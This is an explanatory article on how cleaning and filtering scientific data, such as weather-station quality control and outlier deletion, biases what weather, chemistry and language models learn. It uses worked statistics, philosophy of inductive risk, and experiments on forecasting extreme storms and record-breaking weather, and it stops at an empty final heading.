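# How the cleaning of scientific data shapes what science models learn to value

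## What is scientific data curation, and how can it teach a model to value anything?

Data curation means selecting, correcting, converting and documenting data before training a model on it. Scientists were doing this kind of work long before machine learning. Weather services throw out readings from faulty barometers, for example, and chemists convert measurements to common units before comparing them. People wrote curation rules like these to produce sound forecasts or reliable tables, but researchers now also use the resulting records to train scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on broad scientific data and reused for many tasks. A rule written to protect one forecast can therefore affect every later use of the model.

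The effect is measurable and hard to predict. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared twelve standard curation recipes across 55 combinations of biological dataset and model, holding the amount of data fixed. On one single-cell dataset, the recipe that ranked first for one model ranked eleventh for another. On average, the recipes did no better than a random subset of the same size.

### One pressure reading, from station to training set

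At 18:00 UTC on 27 December 1999, as the storm Martin reached the French coast, a surface station reported an air pressure of 963.5 hectopascals (hPa), the lowest reading of that hour. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa. The report went to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which uses such reports for daily forecasts and for reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The model produces a forecast for the next few hours, called the first guess. Software then adjusts that forecast towards the observations, weighting the forecast and the observations according to their expected errors. The adjusted state becomes the start of the next short forecast.

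A reading has to pass a series of checks before it can adjust anything. *Data usage and quality control in ERA-40, ERA-Interim* (2011) describes them in order. Software looks for gross faults, such as duplicate reports or a ship whose track makes impossible jumps. It thins dense data so that near-identical neighbours do not count several times. It also consults a blocklist of stations whose reports have drifted too far from the model's fields. ECMWF staff review this list every month.

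The reading from Martin failed at the next step, where software compares each observation with the first guess. The check rejects a reading *o* when (*o* − *b*)² > α²(*s*² + *t*²), where *b* is the first guess, *s* and *t* are the expected errors of the reading and of the guess, and α is a limit that people choose. Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, reconstructed the case. With α at about 5, the rule discarded surface pressures that differed from the forecast by more than roughly 6 hPa. ECMWF slides give the model's value in the storm as 970 hPa and note that neighbouring stations supported the lower figure. A hand analysis found every French reading correct, but the check had thrown out most of the readings near the storm's centre. The reanalysis of the time, ERA-Interim, showed a storm that was too weak and too far east.

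In 2009 ECMWF changed the rule so that a reading gradually loses weight the further it is from the forecast, and is rejected outright only at about 15 standard deviations or more. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the storm with the new rule, every station kept at least 16% of its weight, and the storm's centre moved west to the position the barometer readings indicated. ERA5 succeeded ERA-Interim and is the reanalysis that most weather models now train on. It applies the new rule to conventional instruments, according to *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020). The 963.5 hPa reading therefore probably did enter ERA5, at reduced weight.

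However, keeping a reading does not guarantee that the reconstruction will match it. For the storm Lothar, one day earlier, *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) gives a lowest observed pressure of 962.4 hPa, against 978.0 in ERA-Interim. The new rule lowered the reconstructed pressure to 976.9, and a finer grid lowered it to 974.3. Rejecting readings explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from representing a small, violent storm on a coarse grid.

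ERA5 absorbed 94.6 billion observations into its main atmospheric analysis between 1979 and 2019, so people make these choices by setting thresholds and lists rather than by judging each reading. More decisions follow when someone turns the reanalysis into a training set. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) separates curation that serves any model from adaptation for one particular model. Builders of weather models do a good deal of adaptation when they pick the years, the variables and the grid. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, reports using a coarser grid of about 0.9 degrees and replacing ERA5's upper-atmosphere data with data from a corrected rerun, ERA5.1, for a period in which ERA5 has a known bias.

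### Three kinds of model and what training rewards

Training adjusts a model to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. What the model learns depends on the data and on how the loss measures errors.

Weather models learn to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at a given time. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten of them, including GraphCast, Pangu and Aurora, all trained mainly on ERA5. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes ERA5 both as an estimate of the atmosphere's state and as an ideal target for machine learning. Training treats this estimate as the truth, so a model that matched the barometer reading at the centre of the storm Lothar would score worse than one that reproduced ERA5's smoother version of the storm.

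Many of these models train on squared error, and the consequence is easy to work out. Suppose that one weather map has two sequels, equally common in the record: a storm deepens to 960 hPa or stays at 980. A forecast of 970 misses by 10 every time, for an average squared error of 100. A forecast of 960 is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 otherwise, for an average of 200. Training pushes the model to 970, a pressure that never followed that map. In general, for an outcome *Y* and a forecast *f* made from a given input,

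average squared error = variance of *Y* + (average of *Y* − *f*)².

No forecast can reduce the variance. The other term is zero only when *f* equals the average of *Y* for that input, called the conditional average.

Working models show the effect. *AIFS* (2024), which describes ECMWF's machine-learned forecasting system, attributes the growing blur of the system's longer forecasts to the squared-error loss, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) links the same loss to suppressed extremes. This can happen even when no storms have been deleted from the data. Curation changes which values are averaged. If a quality check removes half of the 960s from the record, the same training settles at 973.3.

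Builders can also choose a different loss. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a model whose loss compares a whole set of forecasts with the outcome, so that half the set at 960 and half at 980 scores better than the whole set at 970. The outcome still comes from ERA5.

Interatomic potentials predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on those atoms. They are trained on calculations, usually from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum method for the energies of molecules and solids. The loss typically adds the errors in energy and force. Bluntzer, Tilly and Brunken (2026), in *ChemReporter*, describe five recent collections from Meta that together hold more than half a billion structures. They also note that older collections used inconsistent calculation settings. If someone pools such collections without labelling the settings, the same arrangement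 of atoms can appear with two different energies, and training with a squared-error loss again pulls the prediction toward the value in between.

DFT data need cleaning for their own reasons. A calculation can finish normally in the wrong electronic state, with an energy more than 2 electronvolts (eV) off. Automated generators sometimes place atoms almost on top of each other, and the resulting forces can ruin a training run. Bluntzer and colleagues cite a case in which such faults in the calculations behind SPICE, a widely used dataset, biased the density of liquid water predicted by models trained on it.

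Language models trained on papers learn which text is likely. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that follows. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 90 of 100 papers that begin a sentence in a certain way go on to report a success, the loss is lowest when the model gives success a probability of 0.9. The loss does not depend on the success rate in laboratories, which may be much lower because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

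All these losses add up errors over the records in the dataset. A missing event adds nothing to the sum, so a model can predict any pressure, energy or probability for it without increasing the loss. Training therefore does not directly correct wrong predictions about missing events, though a model may still extrapolate correctly from the records it was trained on.

Tests often have the same blind spot. Bluntzer and colleagues removed about 6,000 of 1.6 million molecular structures, under 0.4%, because they had implausible bonds, extreme forces or forces that did not sum to zero. They then trained two kinds of potential with and without those structures. Cleaning slightly reduced the average force error, from 17.9 to 17.2 thousandths of an eV per ångström for one and from 17.3 to 16.5 for the other. All 100,000 structures in the validation set had passed the same filters. The researchers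 chose this deliberately, because they reasoned that a sensible simulation should never visit the structures they had removed, and they claim no gain for structures that are unusual but valid. The experiment is decent evidence that light cleaning helps on ordinary structures, but it cannot show what happens to valid structures that a stricter filter would have removed.

### What counts as a learned value

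A learned value is a stable preference visible in a model's outputs, such as a lean towards typical, positive or confident answers. The term doesn't imply feelings or intentions. A single forecast of 970 hPa isn't enough to show such a preference, but a model shows one if its forecasts stay near the middle on map after map where the possible outcomes diverge. To attribute the preference to curation, someone has to train the same model on the data before and after cleaning and compare the results. Otherwise the cause could just as well be the loss, as it is in the 970 hPa example.

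Curation can act on a model by three routes:

- **Selection** settles which records remain. The rejected readings from Martin are a case of it.
- **Transformation** alters the records that stay. Aircraft thermometers at cruising height read about 0.2 degrees too warm on average, for instance, and ERA5 estimates and removes a bias for each type of aircraft.
- **Loss of context** leaves the number intact and strips away what qualified it. ECMWF stores its rejections and quality flags in separate files, and ERA5's estimate of its own uncertainty sits in a set of ten parallel reconstructions at half the resolution. A training set built from the main grid alone contains neither, and a value resting on dozens of agreeing stations looks the same as one that rests mostly on the model.

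### Missing at random, or missing because of the value

The harm a gap in the data does depends less on its size than on its cause. Suppose that 1 in 100 of 1,000 pressure readings comes from a storm. The 10 storm readings average 965 hPa and the other 990 average 1,010, so the overall mean is 1,009.55. If a transmission fault destroys 100 readings at random, the mean and the share of storms stay about the same. If instead a quality check removes just 6 readings, all from storms, the mean rises by less than 0.3 hPa, which few people would notice, but storms now make up only about 1 reading in 250 and the spread of the data narrows. A model that learns from this record will treat storms as less than half as common as they are.

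Real pipelines contain both kinds of gap. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) distinguishes them for satellite data. Some exclusions do not depend on the observed value, such as those for failed instruments or extreme viewing angles, while others depend on how far the value lies from the model's. There is also an intermediate kind. From 2004, ECMWF excluded humidity readings taken at night by land stations. This rule does not depend on the value, but it leaves a gap at particular hours, which anyone who knows the rule can allow for.

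The first-guess check is harder to allow for, because it rejects readings that differ too much from the forecast. A reading of 963.5 hPa passes easily if the forecast was 965 and fails if it was 970. Some of the rejected readings are errors that should be removed, such as the above-freezing temperatures that Chinese aircraft reported with a minus sign in the spring of 2007. But when Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of departures from the forecast, they found that for almost all observing systems the outliers did not behave like gross errors unrelated to the weather. Stations in Alpine valleys regularly failed by 5 to 10 standard deviations because the model's terrain was too coarse to include the valleys. Such readings are anomalies, meaning real observations that conflict with expectations from theory or past data, and the check cannot by itself distinguish them from errors.

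Three harms could follow, though the mechanism for each is easier to state than to demonstrate. First, a language model that has read mostly successes may present findings more firmly than the evidence allows. Second, a model may treat an unusual input as more typical than it is, because its training data held few unusual cases that turned out to be real. Third, a model that learned from data with the scatter trimmed and the error bars removed may report a confidence that does not match how often it is right.

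## What does deleting outliers do to the statistics a model learns?

An outlier is a data point far from the rest, whether it is an error or a real event. Curators can't investigate every outlier, so they delete or flag them by rule, and most rules are based only on how far the point is from the rest. The deleted points are usually few, but they account for a disproportionately large share of the data's spread.

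### The common rules and what each assumes

The most familiar rule deletes any value more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, usually three. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The rule suits data that follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, in which only 0.27% of valid values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. It also needs a reliable mean and standard deviation. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), a guide to sorting internet traffic, points out that outliers distort both. For example, if nine readings are 10 and one is 1,000, the mean is 109 and the standard deviation is 313. The reading of 1,000 is then only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps it. No value in a sample of ten can reach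 three, because the largest possible distance in a sample of *n* is (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations.

Interquartile fences avoid that problem. The quartiles Q1 and Q3 cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data, and the rule deletes any value that falls below Q1 or above Q3 by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. A few wild values barely move the quartiles, so the fences catch the 1,000 at once. But the two fences are equally far from their quartiles, which suits symmetrical data best. On normally distributed data, they remove 0.7% of valid points. On an exponential distribution, a rough stand-in for rainfall on wet days, they remove 4.8%, all from the wettest days.

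Range limits require no assumption about how the data are distributed. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes 19 automated checks that the US agency NOAA applies to daily records from more than 40,000 land stations. One check flags any temperature below −89.4°C or above 57.7°C, the lowest and highest temperatures any station on Earth had recorded. It mostly catches wrong units and codes for missing data. It will not flag a reading of 40°C from Norway in January, and someone has to update the limits when a station breaks a record.

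Other NOAA checks compare a reading with nearby stations or with the days around it, assuming that weather varies smoothly between them. That assumption is weaker in mountains. ECMWF's comparison with a short forecast assumes that the forecast is roughly right, which it wasn't during the storm Martin.

Some machine-learning pipelines identify outliers by how difficult they are for the model. *PP-DocBee2* (2025), which describes a model for reading documents rather than scientific data, assumes that losses are normally distributed and drops training samples whose loss exceeds a cutoff one to three standard deviations above the average. Under that assumption, a cutoff of one standard deviation discards 16% of the samples. In a scientific dataset, the hardest samples would include both bad records and genuine surprises. Bluntzer and colleagues warn against using curation to remove structures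 merely because they are difficult for a model.

### How much of the spread a cut removes

The damage from a cut is easy to calculate when all the deleted values are valid. Start with a normal variable *z* with mean 0 and variance 1, and delete everything beyond ±*k*. Write φ(*z*) for the height of the bell curve and Φ(*k*) for the share of values below *k*. The share that survives is *P* = 2Φ(*k*) − 1. The mean stays at 0 by symmetry, so the new variance is the integral of *z*²φ(*z*) from −*k* to *k*, divided by *P*. Since the slope of φ(*z*) is −*z*φ(*z*), integration by parts turns that integral into *P* − 2*k*φ(*k*), which gives

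variance after the cut = 1 − 2*k*φ(*k*) / (2Φ(*k*) − 1).

For a cut at 3, φ(3) is 0.00443 and the surviving share is 0.9973, so the variance is 1 − 0.0266/0.9973 = 0.973. For a cut at 2, φ(2) is 0.0540 and the surviving share is 0.9545, so the variance is 1 − 0.2160/0.9545 = 0.774. Cleaning at three standard deviations therefore barely changes the variance of normal data, while cleaning at two removes almost a quarter of it. Running the rule twice removes more, because the second pass uses the smaller standard deviation left by the first. Two passes at 2 leave only 68% of the original variance.

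Many scientific quantities have heavier tails than the bell curve. Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a convenient example: it looks like a bell curve, but its tails thin out much more slowly. Rescaled to variance 1, its density is 2/(π(1 + *x*²)²). Integrating this density from −*k* to *k* gives the surviving share,

*P* = (2/π)(arctan *k* + *k*/(1 + *k*²)),

and integrating *x*² times the density gives the same expression with a minus sign in the middle. The variance after the cut is the second integral divided by the first:

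(arctan *k* − *k*/(1 + *k*²)) / (arctan *k* + *k*/(1 + *k*²)).

With *k* = 3, arctan 3 is 1.249 and 3/10 is 0.3. The surviving share is 0.6366 × 1.549 = 0.986, and the variance of the remaining points is 0.949/1.549 = 0.613. The cut removes 1.4% of the points and lowers the variance by 39%.

| Cut at | Normal: points removed | Normal: variance left | *t*, 3 d.f.: points removed | *t*, 3 d.f.: variance left |
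|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 77% | 4.1% | 47% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 97% | 1.4% | 61% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | over 99.99% | 0.32% | 75% |

Even a cut at five standard deviations, which almost never removes a point from normal data, removes a quarter of the heavy-tailed distribution's variance. If a data paper reports only the percentage of points removed, readers can't tell these cases apart.

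Deleting outliers also makes a model underestimate how often extreme values occur. In the heavy-tailed example, a value more than three standard deviations from the mean occurs once in 72 draws. A model that fits a bell curve to the full data estimates once in 370, which is already too low by a factor of five. If the same model learns from the cleaned data, its standard deviation shrinks to 0.78 of the true one and its estimate drops by a further factor of about 21, to about once in 7,900.

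Deleting outliers also shifts the average of skewed data. If rainfall on wet days follows an exponential distribution, its standard deviation equals its mean, and a cut three standard deviations above the mean deletes 1.8% of the days and lowers the average by 7.5%. A model trained on squared error learns averages, so it will forecast too little rain.

Deleting outliers also changes how a model predicts outcomes from inputs. If one input explains half the variance of a normally distributed outcome, and a curator deletes every case whose outcome is more than two standard deviations from the mean, the slope of the best-fitting line through the remaining cases is 13% too small. This happens because the deletions removed cases in which an extreme input led to an extreme outcome. A model that learns this line predicts outcomes too close to the average when the input is extreme. With a cutoff of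 three standard deviations, the slope is only 1.4% too small.

*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) gives a more general result for estimators that are more accurate where training data are plentiful than where they are scarce. It derives a mathematical condition under which these estimators fail to capture extremes. The error from the missing tail has a lower bound that random variation in the sample does not remove. The condition does not depend on why the data are scarce, so it applies both to extremes that a filter deleted and to extremes that nobody recorded.

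### When is a flagged value more likely an error?

The calculations so far took every deleted value to be valid. In practice some are errors, and Bayes' rule gives the proportion. It needs the share of all readings that are wrong (*e*), the chance that the rule flags a wrong reading (*a*) and the chance that it flags a valid one (*b*):

probability that a flagged value is an error = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

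Suppose a three-standard-deviation rule catches half of all errors in a million readings, and the valid readings follow the bell curve. If 1 reading in 1,000 is wrong, the rule flags 500 errors and about 2,700 valid readings, so only 16% of the flagged values are errors. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the figure rises to 65%. At that same error rate, it falls to 27% if the valid readings follow the heavy-tailed distribution, because many more of them lie beyond the threshold. Durre, Menne and Vose (2008) note in *Strategies for Evaluating Quality Assurance Procedures* that even when bell-curve data contain no errors, the rule flags 0.27% of readings, all of them real extremes.

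Few curators know *e*, *a* or *b*, so Durre and colleagues estimated the result by hand. They divided daily rainfall totals from US stations by a local benchmark, the 95th percentile of wet-day totals for that time of year. Then they drew ten totals at random from each band of ratios and checked them against neighbouring stations and other records. They estimated that 50% of totals more than 6 times the benchmark were valid, compared with 10% of those more than 9 times and 3% of those more than 12 times. These figures are rough because each band had only ten sampled totals, but the valid share clearly fell as the ratio rose. One valid total, 8.7 times the benchmark, was the 488 mm recorded at a Texas station on 11 September 1971. Hurricane Fern had just come ashore, and several nearby stations reported similar amounts.

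The proportion of flagged values that are errors also varies from place to place. In winter, a threshold of 9 mainly flagged stations in the northern and interior western United States. The flags at the northern stations were mostly right. When Durre and colleagues looked at the original forms from those stations, observers appeared to have written the depth of snow in the space for its water equivalent.

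A threshold that flags mostly errors in one climate can flag mostly valid readings in a warmer one. Suppose a check flags temperatures more than three standard deviations above the old average, and a million readings include 5,000 errors, half of which exceed the limit. In the old climate, about 1,340 valid readings also exceed it, so 65% of the flagged values are errors. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, about 6,200 valid readings exceed the limit, and errors fall to 29% of the flagged values. After a rise of one full standard deviation, they fall to 10%, even though the instruments are as good as before and the rule is the same.

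Something like this has happened in real archives. The first release of COADS, a collection of marine weather records, rejected many of the unusually high water temperatures that ships and buoys measured in the central tropical Pacific during the El Niño of 1982–83, because its limits were too narrow for that region's year-to-year swings. The Antarctic ozone hole is a better-known case in which valid readings fell outside limits set for earlier conditions.

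The same reversal can occur when researchers apply a rule in a new field of study. A force limit tuned on molecules near their resting shape will flag mostly broken calculations for such molecules, but it may flag mostly good ones for molecules in the middle of a reaction, where large forces are normal.

### Which mistake is worse?

No threshold avoids both deleting valid extremes and keeping errors. In the rainfall example, raising the limit from 6 to 9 saves an estimated 557 valid extremes from deletion but lets about 230 errors through. A curator still has to judge whether losing two valid extremes, such as rainfall readings from hurricanes, is worse than keeping one false reading, because these estimates don't measure the harm each mistake does.

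Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". In his example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.3%, the last of which roughly matches the three-standard-deviation rule.

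Rudner was writing about hypotheses, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended his argument to data. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists classified the same liver slides on three occasions and got three different tumour counts. On the last occasion, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless would understate the danger to the public, and calling every one cancerous would burden industry with needless regulation. Douglas adds that deciding whether to keep data or discard them as unreliable carries the same kind of risk.

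Durre and colleagues were open about the judgement built into NOAA's system. They allowed each check to be wrong about at most one in five flagged values, and within that ceiling chose the threshold that caught the most errors. For the rainfall totals, the ceiling would permit a limit of 8, at which an estimated 19% of flagged values are valid. The reading from Hurricane Fern, at 8.7, would then be wrongly flagged. Someone who studies floods might well want a stricter ceiling.

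In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) raises the standard objection, that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more certainty that the batch is safe than a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict on the batch can serve both, but each can decide if given a probability. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that to state a probability is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey denied this but listed it among the most serious difficulties for his view, and philosophers still disagree about who was right.

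For a shared archive, Jeffrey's advice is good. Deleting a reading makes the decision for every later user, including both the dam engineer and the crop forecaster. Dunn et al. flag suspect values in *HadISD*, a global dataset of weather station records, rather than deleting them, so later users can still decide whether to keep them. But a flag gives only a yes or a no, and good probabilities take a lot of work to produce. Durre and colleagues needed about five minutes to judge one value by hand. At that pace, judging the 3.6 million values that NOAA's system flags would take 300,000 hours. The probabilities would have to come from a statistical model of errors, and Rudner's point would apply again, because someone would have to accept that model.

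Whoever trains a model must also decide how much weight each record gets in the loss, a kind of decision that Jeffrey's scientist could leave to others. Giving a record zero weight is the same as deleting it. If the archive supplies probabilities, the person who trains the model chooses the weights. This is an improvement, because that person may know what the model is for, but choosing the weights is still a value judgement.

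Another defence is that the judgement belongs to the profession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to shared standards of inference when they join a field, so individual researchers need not weigh the consequences themselves. This fairly describes how most people come to use three standard deviations as their cutoff, but it gives no reason to think the cutoff suits a training set whose later uses nobody foresaw.

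### The case for deletion

Keeping every value can be much worse than deleting outliers. Suppose that 999 pressure readings average 1,010 hPa with a standard deviation of 10, and one more entry is 9999, a common code for missing data. That entry raises the mean by 9 hPa and the standard deviation to 284. Its squared distance from 1,010 is about 81 million, some 800 times the total for all the other readings. A model that minimises squared error will shift its predictions towards 9999 and fit the real readings less well. The entry also hides other errors, because an impossible pressure of 1,100 hPa is now within a third of a standard deviation of the mean. NOAA therefore applies its range limits before it calculates any station's normal values.

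Neural networks face an added danger, because with squared error a record's influence on the model's weights grows in proportion to the model's error on that record. This is how calculations with overlapping atoms ruin a training run. Bluntzer and colleagues identify forces above 100 electronvolts per ångström as the problem, and an error of that size has nearly 6,000 times the influence of their trained models' typical error.

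Careful cleaning can also be very accurate overall. NOAA's checks flag 0.24% of more than 1.5 billion values, and Durre and colleagues estimate that only 1–2% of the flagged values are valid, which is still 36,000 to 72,000 good readings. The checks could flag much more than 1–2% of all real extremes, because real extremes are scarce.

The benefit is less certain for milder outliers. *CleanML* (2019), which measured the effect of data cleaning on classification tasks, found that removing outliers mostly made no significant difference to performance. It attributes this to errors in detection, which cause good points to be deleted and bad ones to be missed. So the argument for deletion is strong for the 9999s and the overlapping atoms, which no real system could produce, but much weaker for values that are merely unlikely. For those, curators have alternatives, such as reducing a record's weight.

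### Why a test set cleaned the same way hides the damage

Developers usually clean the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, so a model's score covers only the cases that the rule kept. On the heavy-tailed distribution from earlier, for example, a forecast that always gives the mean has no skill, but its average squared error falls from 1 on the full data to 0.61 on data cleaned at three standard deviations. A reader who compared the two scores would credit the unchanged forecast with a 39% improvement.

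Removing severe outcomes from the test data hides the errors of a model that always predicts mild ones. Such a model may then score higher than one that predicts severe outcomes correctly but is slightly less accurate on ordinary days. Developers who choose the deletion threshold by comparing these scores will tend to choose one that deletes too much.

The choice of error measure can affect whether some effects of deleting outliers are visible. In Bluntzer and colleagues' experiment, all the validation structures had passed the training filter. One model's average energy error was almost the same with cleaning (33.0 thousandths of an electronvolt) as without it (33.1), but its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, rose from 59.7 to 62.0. The rise may be chance, since each figure averages only two training runs and the other model improved on both measures, but it is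 still a reason to report both.

An uncleaned test set is not enough on its own either, because an average over many ordinary cases can hide errors on the rare ones. *TailWeather* (2026), a dataset that grades how extreme the weather was at each place and day, describes a small correction trained to adjust finished forecasts from the weather model FourCastNet, with extra weight on extreme cases. At seven days ahead, the correction cut the root-mean-square error of wind speed by 30–55%. But detection of extreme events got worse for every hazard, lead time and test year, by as much as 0.45 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The experiment involved no deletion, and *TailWeather* does not establish the cause, but the result means that a lower average error is not evidence that a model still recognises extremes.

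To find out what a model has failed to learn because of a filter, developers need to score it separately on cases that the filter would have removed but that have been confirmed by other means, as neighbouring rain gauges confirmed Hurricane Fern. Researchers took a similar approach when they trained a weather model without strong cyclones and then tested it on strong cyclones.

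## Can a weather model forecast extremes that were left out of its training data?

Meteorologists call an event a grey swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example of it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created grey swans by removing strong tropical cyclones from ERA5. They trained the weather model FourCastNet on the remaining data, then used it to forecast strong cyclones.

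### Five training sets and twenty storms

FourCastNet predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to produce longer forecasts. Its full training set contains roughly 54,000 six-hourly maps from 1979–2015. To exclude strong cyclones, which have very low pressure at their centres, Sun and colleagues removed every map on which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere between 30°S and 30°N. In the ERA5 dataset, this limit roughly matches storms of Category 3 and above, on a scale that ends at 5. The rule removed a quarter of the maps.

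A model might do worse simply because it has less data. To rule that out, the researchers built another set of the same size by randomly deleting only maps without a strong tropical storm. Two further sets lacked strong storms in just one ocean basin. The researchers trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set, starting from different random weights, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, the study's equivalent of Category 5.

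| Training set | Share of maps removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| All data | None | Storms deepen, though somewhat too little |
| Random removal | 25% | Much the same as with all data |
| No strong tropical storms | 25% | Storms stall near 980 hPa or weaken |
| None in the Western Pacific | About 13% | Western Pacific storms deepen, but less than with all data |
| None in the North Atlantic | About 2% | North Atlantic storms deepen, but less than with all data |

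The models trained without strong tropical storms failed in two ways. When a forecast began a day before the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the predicted pressure fell realistically for about a day, then levelled off and barely dropped below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after that crossing, from a map with a stronger tropical storm than any in the training data, the models predicted that the storm would weaken.

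In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full or randomly thinned data reached Category 5 pressures, about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms began with Lee weakening, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster would have seen what looked like an ordinary Category 3 storm, with no sign of an error. Across all 20 storms, a few of these models' forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

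The problem did not show up in standard scores either. The models trained with and without strong storms had similar errors over the whole globe, over the tropics and on Category 1–2 storms. Tropical cyclones cover too few grid points to affect a global score much. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error rose tenfold at those points, its global root-mean-square error would rise by only about 2%.

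Deleting the same number of maps at random did no visible harm. Whether data are missing at random or because of their value therefore matters in a working model as well as in theory. Any cut at a threshold reduces the variance of the data. A model could in principle still learn from weak storms how strong ones behave, but FourCastNet did not. Its bias towards milder storms is a learned value, and here the selection of data caused it, because the model design and the amount of data stayed the same.

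### Which storms can stand in for the missing ones

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from winter storms in the middle latitudes, but these did not help the model forecast the missing cyclones. Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat that condensing water releases, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm grows from the contrast between warm and cold air, and low pressure there often comes with light winds. Learning how pressure and wind are related in one kind of storm therefore teaches a model little about the other.

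Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. Models trained without one basin's strong storms still forecast deepening for every test storm in that basin, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. The researchers had not expected this transfer between basins, because the input maps implicitly encode location, so the model could have tied strong storms to particular places.

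The rain that fell on Dubai in 2024 suggests that the same thing happens outside controlled experiments. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for the region. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report that Sun's group attributes this success to similar events elsewhere in the training data. A local record may have precedents elsewhere when a model is trained on the whole globe. This one case can't show how often models can learn from events in other regions, but together with the experiment on ocean basins it suggests that a filter does the most damage when it removes a type of event everywhere.

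### What the experiment says about ordinary cleaning

Sun and colleagues deliberately deleted all the strong storms. Routine cleaning rarely removes so much. It drops single readings rather than whole maps, and the storm usually survives in the reanalysis in a weaker form, as Martin did. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a kind of event is entirely missing from the training data. None of the five training sets had half or nine-tenths of the strong storms removed worldwide, so we can't tell from the results how many examples a model needs.

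The experiment also covers only one model and one hazard. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available and took little computing power to train from scratch. They expect newer models to fail in the same way, since most learn by the same principle, but they add that some other extremes might be easier to infer from milder examples. A 2019 experiment on a much simpler system, recounted by Messori and colleagues, gives their expectation some support. In that experiment, a neural network reproduced the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, almost perfectly. When the researchers removed part of the motion from the training data, the network performed very poorly on that part.

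### Records set after training ended

New weather can also be more extreme than anything in the training data, even when no one has removed extremes from it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of such weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records aren't independent events, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

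The researchers compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with five AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi and the operational versions of the first two. Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extreme. The errors of HRES grew much more slowly.

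If a test scores only the cases in which a record fell, a forecaster who predicted extreme heat every day would do well, because false alarms never count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To check for it, Zhang and colleagues took the cases in which HRES and operational GraphCast both predicted a record, whether or not one fell, and found that HRES was still more accurate. That check covers only two models and far fewer cases. In a separate analysis that counted false alarms, HRES also outperformed GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi.

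### Would a perfect forecast fall short too?

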